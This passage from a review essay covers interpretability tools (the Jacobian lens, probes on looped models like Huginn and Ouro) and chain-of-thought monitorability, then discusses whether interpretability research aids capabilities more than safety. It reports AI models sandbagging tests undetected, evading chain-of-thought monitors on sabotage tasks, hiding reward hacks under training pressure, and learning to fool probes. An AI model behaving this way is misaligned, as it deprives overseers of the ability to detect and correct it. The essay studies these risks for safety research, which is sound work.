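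All of the audit evidence comes from the models' developer, and it consists of readings from scenarios, which is weaker than showing that the lens changed a verdict or delayed a release. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) provides an outside check on the underlying science. Wang and Reid repeated the main kinds of experiment on Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary open transformer, and on two looped models, and found similar representations in all three. They also found that the lens can fail without any sign of error. In one looped model, the standard version returned mostly punctuation from the first three passes, although a better-fitted version returned meaningful content from the second pass onwards. An empty reading is therefore weak evidence that a model is not thinking about something.

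### Monitors without an account of the algorithm

A monitor can detect something in a model without an explanation of how the model computes it. Zhang and colleagues, for example, can recognise correct answers without knowing how the model judges them. Barez and colleagues list the question of when mechanistic understanding is necessary among the field's open problems. They also consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the failures that behavioural tests handle badly, such as deliberate deception.

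Understanding the mechanism better could help most when labels are scarce. A developer can label thousands of wrong answers automatically, but there are few confirmed cases of a released model secretly pursuing its own goal. The Jacobian lens avoids the need for labelled cases by using the model's general tendency to turn activations into words. It requires knowing the format in which the model stores certain thoughts, but not the algorithm that produces them.

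That knowledge has also led to a safety method other than monitoring. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, teaching it what to say when interrupted might change how it reasons when nobody interrupts. Gurnee and colleagues stopped Haiku 4.5 partway through thousands of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on reflections that drew on ethical principles. They then tested it without asking for reflection. On transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 means presenting the bug as real. Removing the directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the score back to 0.22, so the training seems to have worked as expected, by changing the representations the model reasons with. They compared the trained model with the original, so the result doesn't show whether training directly on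 honest answers would work as well.

For state tracking, planning and self-correction, the benefits to monitoring are still mostly potential. CodeLlama seems to gather a box's contents only when the text names the box, so someone could monitor what an agent believes about a file by mentioning the file and reading the activations at that point. Tang and colleagues didn't test such a monitor. Bush and colleagues used probes to read planned routes in Sokoban, but training the probes didn't require knowing how the network searched. The lens detected a planned rhyme before Sonnet 4.5 wrote the line, but that falls far short of detecting a harmful plan.

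Research on self-correction comes closest to showing that a monitor improved because researchers understood the mechanism. Bertolazzi and colleagues explained why small models miss wrong sums, and their explanation led to a repair that made the models better at judging solutions. It also implies that a monitor that probes only the models' early consistency check would probably miss the same errors. Such predictions may be the most useful thing an overseer can get from understanding the algorithm, because a probe's score on familiar examples doesn't show where it will fail.

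None of these studies compares a monitor designed around a known mechanism with an ordinary one. To compare them fairly, researchers would train both on the same labelled examples, choosing the layers and tokens for the first from an account of the algorithm and for the second by trial and error. They would then measure how much each misses on a new kind of task when both raise the same number of false alarms.

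## When a stronger reasoner is harder to monitor

Even a good monitor can become less useful if the model it watches stops writing down some of its reasoning steps. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines a model's monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from its reasoning and actions. Two models can solve the same problems equally well and still differ greatly in monitorability, so the method a developer uses to improve a model's reasoning matters as well as the size of the improvement.

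### How design affects what a model has to write

Suppose a task takes m steps, each depending on the one before, and a model can carry out k of them in its activations before it has to write down a result. Ignoring shortcuts such as the associative scan, the model must write at least

⌈m/k⌉ − 1

intermediate results, where the brackets mean rounding up. On a 60-step task, that is five results if k = 10, two if k = 20, and none if k = 60. Looping a transformer's layers raises k. Recurrence from token to token, which Mozer and colleagues recommend, goes further, because the hidden chain of computation can grow with the text even when the text contains none of the reasoning.

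The formula gives only the minimum a model must write. Reasoning models usually write far more, and a monitor can use the extra text too. But a model can omit any step it doesn't need to write, for example because its training rewarded short answers or because the step would reveal a forbidden plan.

The ways of improving reasoning described so far differ in how much written reasoning they leave for an overseer to read. A model that gets better at finding mistakes in its written reasoning still writes that reasoning out. A probe that stops a model early removes some text, but mostly what comes after the model has settled on an answer. A looped design can remove the need for text before the answer, where an overseer would look for the reasons behind it.

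### The case for avoiding some routes

Korbak and colleagues (2025) called chain-of-thought monitoring promising but possibly fragile. They recommended that developers of the most advanced models consider how their decisions affect it, which would include the choice of architecture. They also asked developers to report such changes, according to Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). A stronger version of the argument is that a move to long, unwritten reasoning could reduce overseers' insight into models by more than successful interpretability research would increase it.

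The strength of this argument depends on how much the text helps a monitor. OpenAI found in an earlier study that monitoring a model's chain of thought worked far better than monitoring only its actions and final outputs, and that monitorability improved as models reasoned for longer. But overseers would lose little if models stopped writing the performative text that Boppana and colleagues found on easy questions. Complicated sabotage is probably more like the harder questions, where the text was more informative.

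Developers sometimes have an alternative that is easier to monitor. Inc. Russia reports that, in earlier OpenAI research, a fairly small model with a long chain of thought could sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The small model was easier to monitor but needed more computation. A company that answers millions of requests would need that extra computation for every one, whereas looped designs may offer savings. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that its looped models substantially outperform ordinary transformers at about the same training cost.

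The argument would be much weaker if overseers could read the unwritten reasoning directly. Researchers have tested whether this is possible in small looped models with public parameters.

### Watching a looped model change its answer

In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) studied Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that runs the same four layers repeatedly before it produces a token. Its developers varied the number of repetitions during training, so the final layers learned to turn the activation after any repetition into an output. Cui and Ye could therefore stop the model after each of 30 repetitions and see which answer it would have given.

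Cui and Ye used 260 questions with four possible answers each. Asked how starfish are classified, the model at first gave the options similar probabilities, then favoured "fish", and finally changed to "echinoderm". They counted a change as backtracking if one answer led for at least three repetitions in a row, then another led for at least three and became the final answer. The model backtracked in 32% of cases. In 72% of these, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, as "fish" was in the starfish example.

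Cases with backtracking had 34% higher accuracy. This is presumably a relative difference, because the model's new answer was correct in only 52% of reversals. If so, accuracy was about 52% with backtracking and 39% without. Cui and Ye conclude that backtracking improves accuracy, but they only compared two groups of cases. The model may backtrack more often on questions that it can already answer correctly and where the tempting option is easy to reject. To test whether backtracking caused the difference, they would have had to prevent the reversals and see whether accuracy fell.

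They did test the effect of difficulty directly, by changing the wrong options and keeping the question the same. The model's probabilities took 54% more repetitions to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated. When none of the options was correct, the probabilities stayed spread out to the end.

So an overseer can see a model revise its answer even when the model writes nothing. Cui and Ye go further and call looped models "a uniquely transparent form of adaptive compute". But their method shows which of four listed answers the model favours, not why, and an overseer rarely has a list of everything an agent might be considering. In an earlier study of Huginn, cited by Wang and Reid, Lu and colleagues looked for the intermediate steps themselves. They found little evidence of a readable chain of thought in the activations, and two ways of decoding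 the same activations gave systematically different results.

### Where a linear reading fails

The Jacobian lens translates activations into words, so it doesn't require a list of answers. Wang and Reid applied it to Huginn and to Ouro, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its whole stack of 48 layers four times. In one prompt, they asked for the currency of "the country shaped like a boot". In Ouro's first pass, the lens listed words such as "footwear". In the second, it listed "Italy", which isn't in the prompt and remained readable in the third and fourth passes.

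These readings required a separate lens for each pass, because a single lens fitted to the model's final output failed at the boundaries between passes. Wang and Reid tested this by using the same kind of averaged matrix to carry an activation from the second pass into the third. Both passes represented Italy, but the concept was unrecognisable after the transfer. In an ordinary transformer, a matrix spanning 39 layers preserved the concept.

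Wang and Reid trace the failure to Ouro's training, which requires the activation at the end of every pass to be readable as an output token. The model converts its conclusions into that form, and the next pass converts them back in a way that no single matrix can reproduce. Huginn's training has no such requirement, and "Tokyo", the unspoken answer to one question, stayed readable through all 16 repetitions. Even in Huginn, each lens worked only within about two repetitions of the point it was fitted to.

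Loops also complicate experiments that test what a representation does. When Wang and Reid swapped one concept for another in all of Ouro's remaining passes, the answer changed as intended in 38% of trials, close to the 42% they found in an ordinary transformer. Swapping the concept only in the second pass worked in 21% of trials, because later passes partly rebuilt the original concept from the prompt.

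Deleting a single concept in the second pass changed none of the 42 answers that the model had got right. Deleting ten directions in the same pass left only 6 of the 42 correct. An overseer who deleted one suspicious concept in one pass might therefore wrongly conclude that the model wasn't using it.

The lens has another weakness, which also applies to ordinary transformers. It measures how activations influence a model's output, so it can miss information that the model is storing but not yet using. Wang and Reid asked all three of their models to think of a concept that wasn't in the prompt, and the lens didn't detect it in any of them. The lens can't show whether the models ignored the request or held the concept in a form it doesn't detect. A monitor might similarly miss a plan that an agent is saving for later.

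Much of what the lens found in ordinary transformers therefore survives in looped ones, but only if someone fits the lens to the particular design and checks that it works there. Training also affects readability. Directly decoding the activation at the end of Ouro's third pass already gave the model's final token 92% of the time, while in Huginn direct decoding matched the final token at only 15% to 25% of positions. Developers might therefore recover some readability by training a looped model to make its intermediate states decodable, though knowing the next token is much less informative than knowing the model's reason for choosing it. Ouro and Huginn are also just two small models, and they differ in both training and architecture.

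### Turning an internal signal into a reward

Interpretability can also affect monitoring if developers train a model on the signals that monitors use. In reinforcement learning, the reward usually comes from checking the final answer or from another model's judgement. It could also come from a probe, such as the one Zhang and colleagues built to recognise correct intermediate answers. This is attractive because a probe can score every step, even on tasks with no answer key, and can use information the model has but doesn't write down.

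Training changes the activations the probe reads. If training shifts the activation h by a vector δ, a linear probe's score, w·h + b, changes by w·δ, whether or not the answer has improved. The model may learn to reason better, or it may only learn to produce activations that score well on the probe. Developers trained the probe on the original model's activations, so its past accuracy doesn't show which has happened. They can find out by checking against independent answers, but if they have those, they need the probe less.

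For safety, the second outcome is worse than a wasted training run. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever a probe detects deception, on tasks where deception also earns a higher reward. Training then favours deception that the probe misses. An essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten makes this case against penalising concepts, and points out that training can move a concept to another direction in the activations. A low probe score, which was some evidence of honesty before the training, may afterwards mean only that the model has learned to get low scores.

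Developers can also misjudge what a signal means. The same essay describes how Anthropic blocked features for security risks and unsafe code in its Mythos model, expecting it to behave less recklessly, but it behaved more recklessly. The model had apparently been using those features to recognise that an action was dangerous and hold back. Anthropic was only steering the model, but a reward that penalised the features could have made the mistake permanent.

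Google reports a similar effect with written reasoning in its safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). In a small training run that put pressure on the model's visible thoughts, signs of reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) rose by 26% in relative terms, while the vocabulary of hacking fell by 61%. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the text rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run. If the 26% reflects the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

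That experiment shows how training on a monitored signal can make it less reliable, but not how strong the effect would be for activations. Activations could be harder to disguise, because the model needs them to do the task, or easier, because they have thousands of dimensions and a probe reads only one direction.

Some uses of interpretability in training avoid much of this risk. Gurnee and colleagues made Haiku 4.5 more honest by training it on ethical reflections, without rewarding it for what the Jacobian lens showed. They later used the lens's directions to check why the training had worked, and this check was still informative because the training hadn't targeted it. However, the method lacks the step-by-step feedback that makes probes attractive as rewards, and it needs someone to write down what good reasoning looks like.

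### GPT-6 Astra

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and announced that it was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

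The same document also gives reasons to be less alarmed. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in ordinary-looking text, so it may be able to evade monitors largely on tasks that need little reasoning. The findings also come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That comparison is less reassuring if the flags depended partly on the chain of thought, because a less monitorable model would then receive fewer flags for the same behaviour.

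Models quickly became better at controlling their own reasoning. OpenAI tests this by giving a model rules for its reasoning, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". In March 2026, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking followed such rules in 0.3% of chains of thought 10,000 characters long. OpenAI concluded at the time that this kind of control was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring. Astra's system card gives success rates for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens: 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra. The March figure isn't directly comparable because it is for longer chains, where control is harder.

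The cause is disputed. Press reports said Astra uses a looped design, and Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* describes a change that lets OpenAI's models think longer before they write each token of reasoning. Tomek Korbak, first author on the 2025 paper, who was then working at OpenAI, said the company believed the drop came from a jump in intelligence, not from the architecture or from direct training pressure on the chain of thought.

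In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), co-written by Korbak, gave architecture a larger role. It measured monitorability indirectly, by how well a model reasons without a chain of thought and how well it can control the one it writes. Some architectural changes improved unwritten reasoning, as did lower perplexity in the base model. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control. Reinforcement learning had greatly reduced control in the March study, so its effect may depend on how developers apply it.

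These findings don't contradict Korbak's statement outright, because a type of change can weaken monitorability in general and still account for little of the drop in one model. To measure how much of Astra's drop comes from the loops, OpenAI would have to compare Astra with a version trained the same way without them, and its safety overview reports no such comparison. The size of the increase in unwritten reasoning is also uncertain. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated a large jump on mathematics problems but warned that Astra might have seen some of them in training.

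Avoiding loops may not be enough to protect monitoring. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) argues that better base models consistently do more without written reasoning, and that changes in architecture can add to this. If so, an ordinary transformer also becomes harder to monitor as it improves, and any finding that lowers perplexity by helping a model predict text better contributes a little. Loops would then speed up an existing decline. However, neither of OpenAI's measures is the same as evading a monitor. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the November study, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evasion in some tests.

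Many of the experts who objected to the reported design worried less about Astra than about other companies copying it and looping their models further, until the reasoning became completely opaque (Fortune, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist and a co-author of the 2025 paper, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

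The decline continued in OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Monitors with access to the model's actions as well as its reasoning could still catch the sabotage and escape attempts that OpenAI tested.

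## Whether understanding reasoning helps capabilities more than safety

Redesigning a model to reason better can leave overseers with less of that reasoning to read, so people who study reasoning have to consider who will benefit most from their findings. Interpretability researchers debated this publicly in 2023, before companies had released reasoning models. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) presents considerations on both sides and includes the opinions of five people in the field.

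Stephen Casper and Nate Soares signed with their full names. "Neel" is evidently Neel Nanda, since he mentions his own work on a phenomenon called grokking, and the post elsewhere credits that work to Nanda. "Lucius" is probably Lucius Bushnaq, who co-wrote the paper by Sharkey and colleagues. "Richard" gave no surname. Soares also published his own post, *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), under the username So8res.

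### The case for worry

The case for worry has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To audit a model that reasons, an overseer has to know the algorithm it uses.
2. Anyone who knows the algorithm can see how to improve it.
3. Far more people earn their living by improving models than by overseeing them.
4. Findings about reasoning therefore help capabilities more than safety.

None of the participants argued in exactly this form, but each part had its defenders.

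Lucius set the highest standard for auditing. He thought that reliably detecting deception would probably require understanding language models well enough to write one by hand in the programming language C, without any training, that performs about as well as GPT-2. One objection is that an overseer often needs only a reliable sign of trouble. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 study that used activations to detect hidden bad behaviour in sleeper agents, which are models deliberately trained to hide such behaviour during ordinary tests. They also report that current mechanistic tools have given no clear advantage to AI agents that investigate other models. An audit can therefore succeed without explaining the model's algorithm, although an explanation would help an overseer predict where a probe will fail.

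Lucius also gave the best reason to think that understanding models helps developers improve them. Developers found today's architectures mostly by guesswork, so he saw little sign that they are close to the best that existing hardware and data allow. Hobbhahn and Chan describe three ways interpretability research could improve capabilities. An attempt to make a network more interpretable might also make it more capable, a finding might give engineers an idea for a new design, or a tool might speed up their experiments by showing whether a model has learned a concept.

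Casper replied that methods for making networks more interpretable usually make them perform worse, with exceptions such as model editing and some architectures. This answers only the first of those possibilities, because studying an existing model doesn't make it worse. The later research on reasoning supports a better objection, that knowing what limits a model often doesn't lead to a useful fix. Olmo Hybrid's state-tracking change made no consistent difference to how well it predicted text, and steering a model's confidence hardly changed its accuracy.

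The premise about who does the work is the least controversial. Hobbhahn and Chan point out that most people in machine learning want better performance, either for its own sake or because their careers depend on it, so a widely read finding mostly reaches people with that goal. But the size of this audience does not determine how much it gains from the finding. Casper added that the same worry applies to basic machine learning research in general. He thought it was more important to ask the question about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, because it was already changing the world.

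The number of human researchers would also matter less if AI systems did much of the research. A forum post, *Isn't mechinterp basically setting out to build tools for AI self-improvement?*, raises the possibility that models could use interpretability to improve themselves. The balance between capabilities and safety benefits would then depend on whether AI systems are better at improving models or at checking them.

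Soares defended a version of the conclusion that concerns timing. He guessed that interpretability research was not yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities. But if it progressed far enough to make a real difference to safety, he expected researchers to find serious capability improvements first.

He offered this as a guess, but there is a good argument for it. Barez and colleagues imagine an analysis that covers 30% of a model's computations and finds no sign of deception. The deception could still be in the other 70%. An engineer who wants a better model only needs to find one part worth improving within the 30%. Partial understanding may therefore help engineers improve models long before it is enough to justify trusting them.

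Nanda disagreed about the balance, expecting the benefits for capabilities and safety to arrive together. He considered interpretability far better overall than most capabilities work. Richard thought that publishing almost all interpretability research was clearly good and that the worry was much less important than others. Soares himself considered it much more important to keep direct capabilities research private.

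The conclusion also does not follow from the three premises, because a large field could get more total use out of a finding than a small field and still speed up by less.

### The opposing case

The opposing case rests on the claims that interpretability has produced few capability gains so far, and that one more insight adds little to the very large capabilities field but a lot to safety research, which has so little to build on.

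On the first claim, Hobbhahn and Chan knew of only two architecture papers that drew on interpretability in an important way, both inspired by induction heads. The objection is that a short record is weak evidence about rare, large effects. Most findings change almost nothing, but a few, such as the original transformer paper, change the whole field. Someone who has published five minor results without harm has therefore learned little about the risk of publishing a major one. Hobbhahn and Chan's example is superposition, in which networks pack more concepts into an activation than it has dimensions. A breakthrough there might make models much easier for researchers to read, and might also cut the compute transformers need by a factor of ten.

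One argument against expecting spillover is that thousands of specialists are already trying to improve models, so a team with a different aim is unlikely to find something they have missed. This fits Hobbhahn and Chan's observation that most advances have come from general insights combined with trial and error.

However, trial and error gets more expensive as models grow. One commenter under Soares's post had doubted that interpretability would help capabilities, but came to think that researchers might turn to it for ideas as costs rise. Orgad and colleagues describe the same prospect as a benefit, suggesting that interpretability could narrow down which architecture changes are worth trying, which would save labour and compute.

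An example with invented figures illustrates the claim that safety starts from less. Suppose that 10,000 people work on capabilities and 500 on oversight, and that a finding saves each group 1,000 person-months of work. The saving is a tenth of a month per person in capabilities and two months per person in oversight, so oversight gains 20 times as much per person.

But some findings speed up all of a group's work instead of saving a fixed amount of it. If a debugging tool makes safety and capabilities researchers 2% faster, and each group has 50 months of work left, both finish about one month sooner, whatever their size. The safety field's small size is therefore a good reason to publish a finding that saves a particular piece of work, but a weaker reason to publish a general tool.

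Orgad and colleagues note that most interpretability methods need a model's parameters and activations, which companies usually keep private for their most powerful models. A company can use a published method both to improve its model and to monitor it, but an independent overseer without access can't use the method to monitor the model. Part of the safety benefit therefore depends on whether the company chooses to do the monitoring itself.

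### Why the record is thin

Hobbhahn and Chan, Lucius, and Nanda all attributed the lack of capability gains to interpretability still being too weak to be useful. Hobbhahn and Chan thought that a tool's usefulness for capabilities was probably proportional to its usefulness for safety, so if interpretability began to succeed, it would advance both.

If interpretability had done little for capabilities because it was weak, it had done little for safety for the same reason. We should then expect the benefits to both to grow as interpretability improves, but we can't tell from this which will grow faster.

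Interpretability has improved considerably since 2023, and researchers can now change some models' answers by swapping an intermediate step that the model never writes down. This progress allows a rough test of whether interpretability has added little to capabilities only because it was weak. If that were the whole explanation, capability gains should be largest where understanding is deepest, but they are not. Some of the clearest savings in computation came from probes that stop a model once it has settled on an answer, and building them did not require knowing how the model reaches the answer. Researchers understand much more about how small transformers track permutations, but that knowledge has mainly let them choose which of two solutions a toy model learns.

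Another part of the explanation is that interpretability competes with ordinary methods for improving reasoning. Reinforcement learning improved reasoning more than the steering vectors meant to reproduce its effects. Better interpretability wouldn't remove that competition, although rising training costs might weaken it.

The test can't rule out large gains later. Companies may have used findings without saying so, and the field is still far from Lucius's standard. According to Barez and colleagues, one team explained in 2023 how small networks learn group operations, such as combining permutations. A second team showed in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete, and a third showed in 2025 that both teams' explanations were incomplete. If large gains come only when researchers can write a language model by hand, the evidence so far is little help in predicting them. Weak interpretability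 is probably one reason so few gains are documented, but not the only one.

### Differential progress

Both cases depend on differential progress, which is the change in safety's position relative to capabilities. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, gives a reason to focus on it in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He argues that nobody can stop AI from advancing, but that people can change the order in which they build things.

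Let D be the month in which a dangerous capability arrives, and O the month in which overseers become able to handle it. The margin is D − O, which is positive if the overseers are ready in time. Suppose a finding brings the capability forward by a months and oversight forward by b months. Then

new margin = (D − a) − (O − b) = (D − O) + (b − a).

If a finding brings the capability forward by a months and oversight forward by b months, the overseers' margin changes by b − a. For example, if the capability would arrive in month 60 and oversight in month 66, overseers are six months late. A finding with a = 1 and b = 3 moves these dates to months 59 and 63. The danger then arrives sooner, but overseers are only four months late.

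Two hypothetical cases show what determines whether the net effect is positive or negative. In the first, researchers discover why a model overlooks certain errors in its own reasoning. Overseers learn where their monitors will fail, which brings adequate oversight forward by three months. Developers use the same discovery to repair the model, and the dangerous capability depends on that repair. If they could have made the same improvement a month later through more training, the discovery brings the capability forward by one month, so a is 1. If they would have needed another six months, a is 6.

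In the second case, researchers identify a bottleneck and developers remove it with a looped design, which brings the capability forward by one month. The research also helps overseers understand the model better, which gains them two months. But if the new design lets the model stop writing out its reasoning, overseers lose the text they relied on and need three extra months to replace it. Their net gain is 2 − 3 = −1 month.

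| Invented case | Assumption | a | b | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooked errors | Developers would soon have found another way | 1 | 3 | +2 |
| Overlooked errors | Developers would have needed six more months | 6 | 3 | −3 |
| Looped design | The model still writes out its reasoning | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Looped design | The model stops writing out its reasoning | 1 | −1 | −2 |

In the first case, the sign depends on how quickly developers would have made the same gain without the finding. In the second, it depends on how the new design affects monitoring. Keeping the capability gain small would not be enough in the second case, because the margin would shrink even if a were zero.

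A commenter under Soares's post proposed a similar trade. They imagined a world five years later in which interpretability tools had put capabilities six months further ahead, but everyone could look inside their models fairly easily and did so. They preferred this to a world without the tools. In the model, a is 6, so the trade improves the margin only if the tools bring adequate oversight forward by more than six months, and the commenter didn't estimate how far forward they would bring it.

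The model leaves out several things. Changing the margin from −2 to +1 probably matters more than changing it from −20 to −17, because only the first change gets overseers ready in time. Overseers might also never reach an adequate standard, in which case O has no date and the margin is undefined. Finally, a and b can affect each other. Barez and colleagues point out that delaying deployment reduces the real-world feedback available to safety research, so holding back a capability could also slow oversight.

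Hobbhahn and Chan suggest that a breakthrough which made transformers both cheaper and easier to interpret might be better for the world than an equal gain from making models larger. In the model, both would have the same a, but the breakthrough would have a higher b. They also expect that developers would soon modify the new design by trial and error in ways that made it harder to interpret. The capability gain would then outlast much of the safety gain.

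### Positions in 2026

In May 2026, Orgad and colleagues argued that interpretability should aim at performance as well as safety. They attribute the opposing view, that safety is the field's only proper goal, to Nanda and others. They cite Soares's post among those that treat performance gains as a dual-use problem. Their framework starts from what people need from AI systems, which can include greater accuracy.

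Orgad and colleagues don't estimate whether capabilities or safety gains more, so their position doesn't contradict Soares's prediction about timing. They disagree with the safety-only view about what the field should value. A finding that helps a model read X-rays more accurately may not improve any dangerous capability. General reasoning is a harder case, because the same improvement could help a model both answer medical questions and evade its overseers.

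Potts goes further and urges researchers to look for methods with a clear path from analyzing models to improving them. If many follow that advice, the past record will become a poor guide to future capability gains.

Barez and colleagues argue that dual use does not justify restricting interpretability research. They say that advances in understanding complex systems have often strengthened both attack and defence, and that openness lets other people check results and find hidden failures. But they mainly discuss dual use by attackers. For example, someone who learns how a model recognises dangerous requests might write one that it fails to recognise. Their argument for openness doesn't directly address the worry that developers will use findings to build models that reason better.

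Although they generally support openness, they also say researchers should weigh the harm of publishing detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour and sometimes withhold them. Before describing how a deployed model fails, researchers should work with its developer to fix the problem.

### What a researcher can do

Researchers first choose what to study, and Nanda considered this choice more important than rules about publication, because a project that would be harmful to publish was probably the wrong project. He wanted the field to admire scientific understanding, and said he would be sad if it started giving the most status to people who made models perform better. Casper gave similar advice, and added that people who do risky work should have no financial stake in the results.

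Nanda suggests asking whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of models. In state tracking, for example, studying when an agent's record of a file becomes readable in its activations would help someone build a monitor. Designing a layer that can follow more updates would mostly help developers.

The weakness of this approach is that researchers can't always predict how people will use their results. Orgad and colleagues cite David Bau, who argues for curiosity-driven research because nobody yet knows which techniques will become useful. Nanda thought trying to trace every indirect effect would paralyse people, and he judged superposition worth studying despite its possible benefits for capabilities.

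A researcher can also test a finding against simple baselines, as Orgad and colleagues recommend. These tests give evidence about both a and b, because a method that does no better than a good prompt or a text monitor is unlikely to bring either date forward. Barez and colleagues propose that funders make a similar comparison by estimating how much a large interpretability project would improve safety compared with other uses of the money.

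Orgad and colleagues say that people who build models need decisive evidence that interpretability methods beat the alternatives with little extra effort, and that such evidence is mostly lacking. A published win on a reasoning benchmark would provide that evidence, which could lead model builders to use the method to improve capabilities. Researchers who are worried about spillover should therefore test a method against baselines before deciding how widely to share it.

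Sharing in stages is Hobbhahn and Chan's main proposal. They describe four levels with increasingly large audiences:

1. a private document for a few trusted people;
2. a post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where they think the share of readers who care about alignment is highest;
3. a public preprint;
4. a paper at a major conference.

Results with high potential to advance capabilities would start at the first level, and harmless ones could go straight to a wide audience. The levels don't reliably limit who sees a result, since a popular social media thread can spread a forum post far beyond its usual readers, as happened with Nanda's work on grokking.

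They recommend the most caution for basic insights into how networks work, because these could change architectures or training. They consider detection methods such as probing less risky, and further examples of a known kind of mechanism less risky still. Probing is slightly riskier than they suggest, now that developers can use probes to shorten a model's reasoning, but the savings from this matter much less than a new architecture would.

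Soares wanted something more permanent than a first private stage, and proposed a network across organisations whose members would share findings freely with one another and commit not to use them to advance capabilities. Lucius thought the network would need rules for whom to trust, and perhaps confidentiality agreements based on honour rather than law. He wanted people to set these up before anyone made a discovery that needed them. The arrangement would be hard to enforce if members worked at companies that also build models, since outsiders could not see what those companies learned from the findings.

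Staged sharing can protect oversight as well as slow capabilities progress. Hobbhahn and Chan warn that if researchers publish every test for deception, developers may train models to pass those tests, so they recommend keeping some unpublished. Barez and colleagues similarly worry that capable models may learn to arrange their computations in ways that researchers can't read with published methods.

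The remaining option is to publish freely, which Richard supported for almost everything. Nanda came close to this position because he wanted a large field that included academics with no special interest in safety. Publication brings in newcomers, helps researchers build reputations and exposes their mistakes. One commenter under Soares's post also argued that secrecy does more harm than people assume, because interpretability tools improve through thousands of small changes by their users. This argument is strong for releasing software but weaker for releasing a single insight into how to build a model that reasons better, because developers could use that insight at once.

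Another commenter worried that if cautious researchers kept quiet, the most advanced systems might come from teams that share everything and expect that greater capability will solve the safety problem by itself. This is a reason for cautious researchers to remain involved, but they can do that without publishing every result.

Researchers cannot take back a finding once others have read it, but those who first share it with a small group can still publish it later. In the meantime, they miss some months of outside criticism and of help from newcomers, whom such groups usually leave out.
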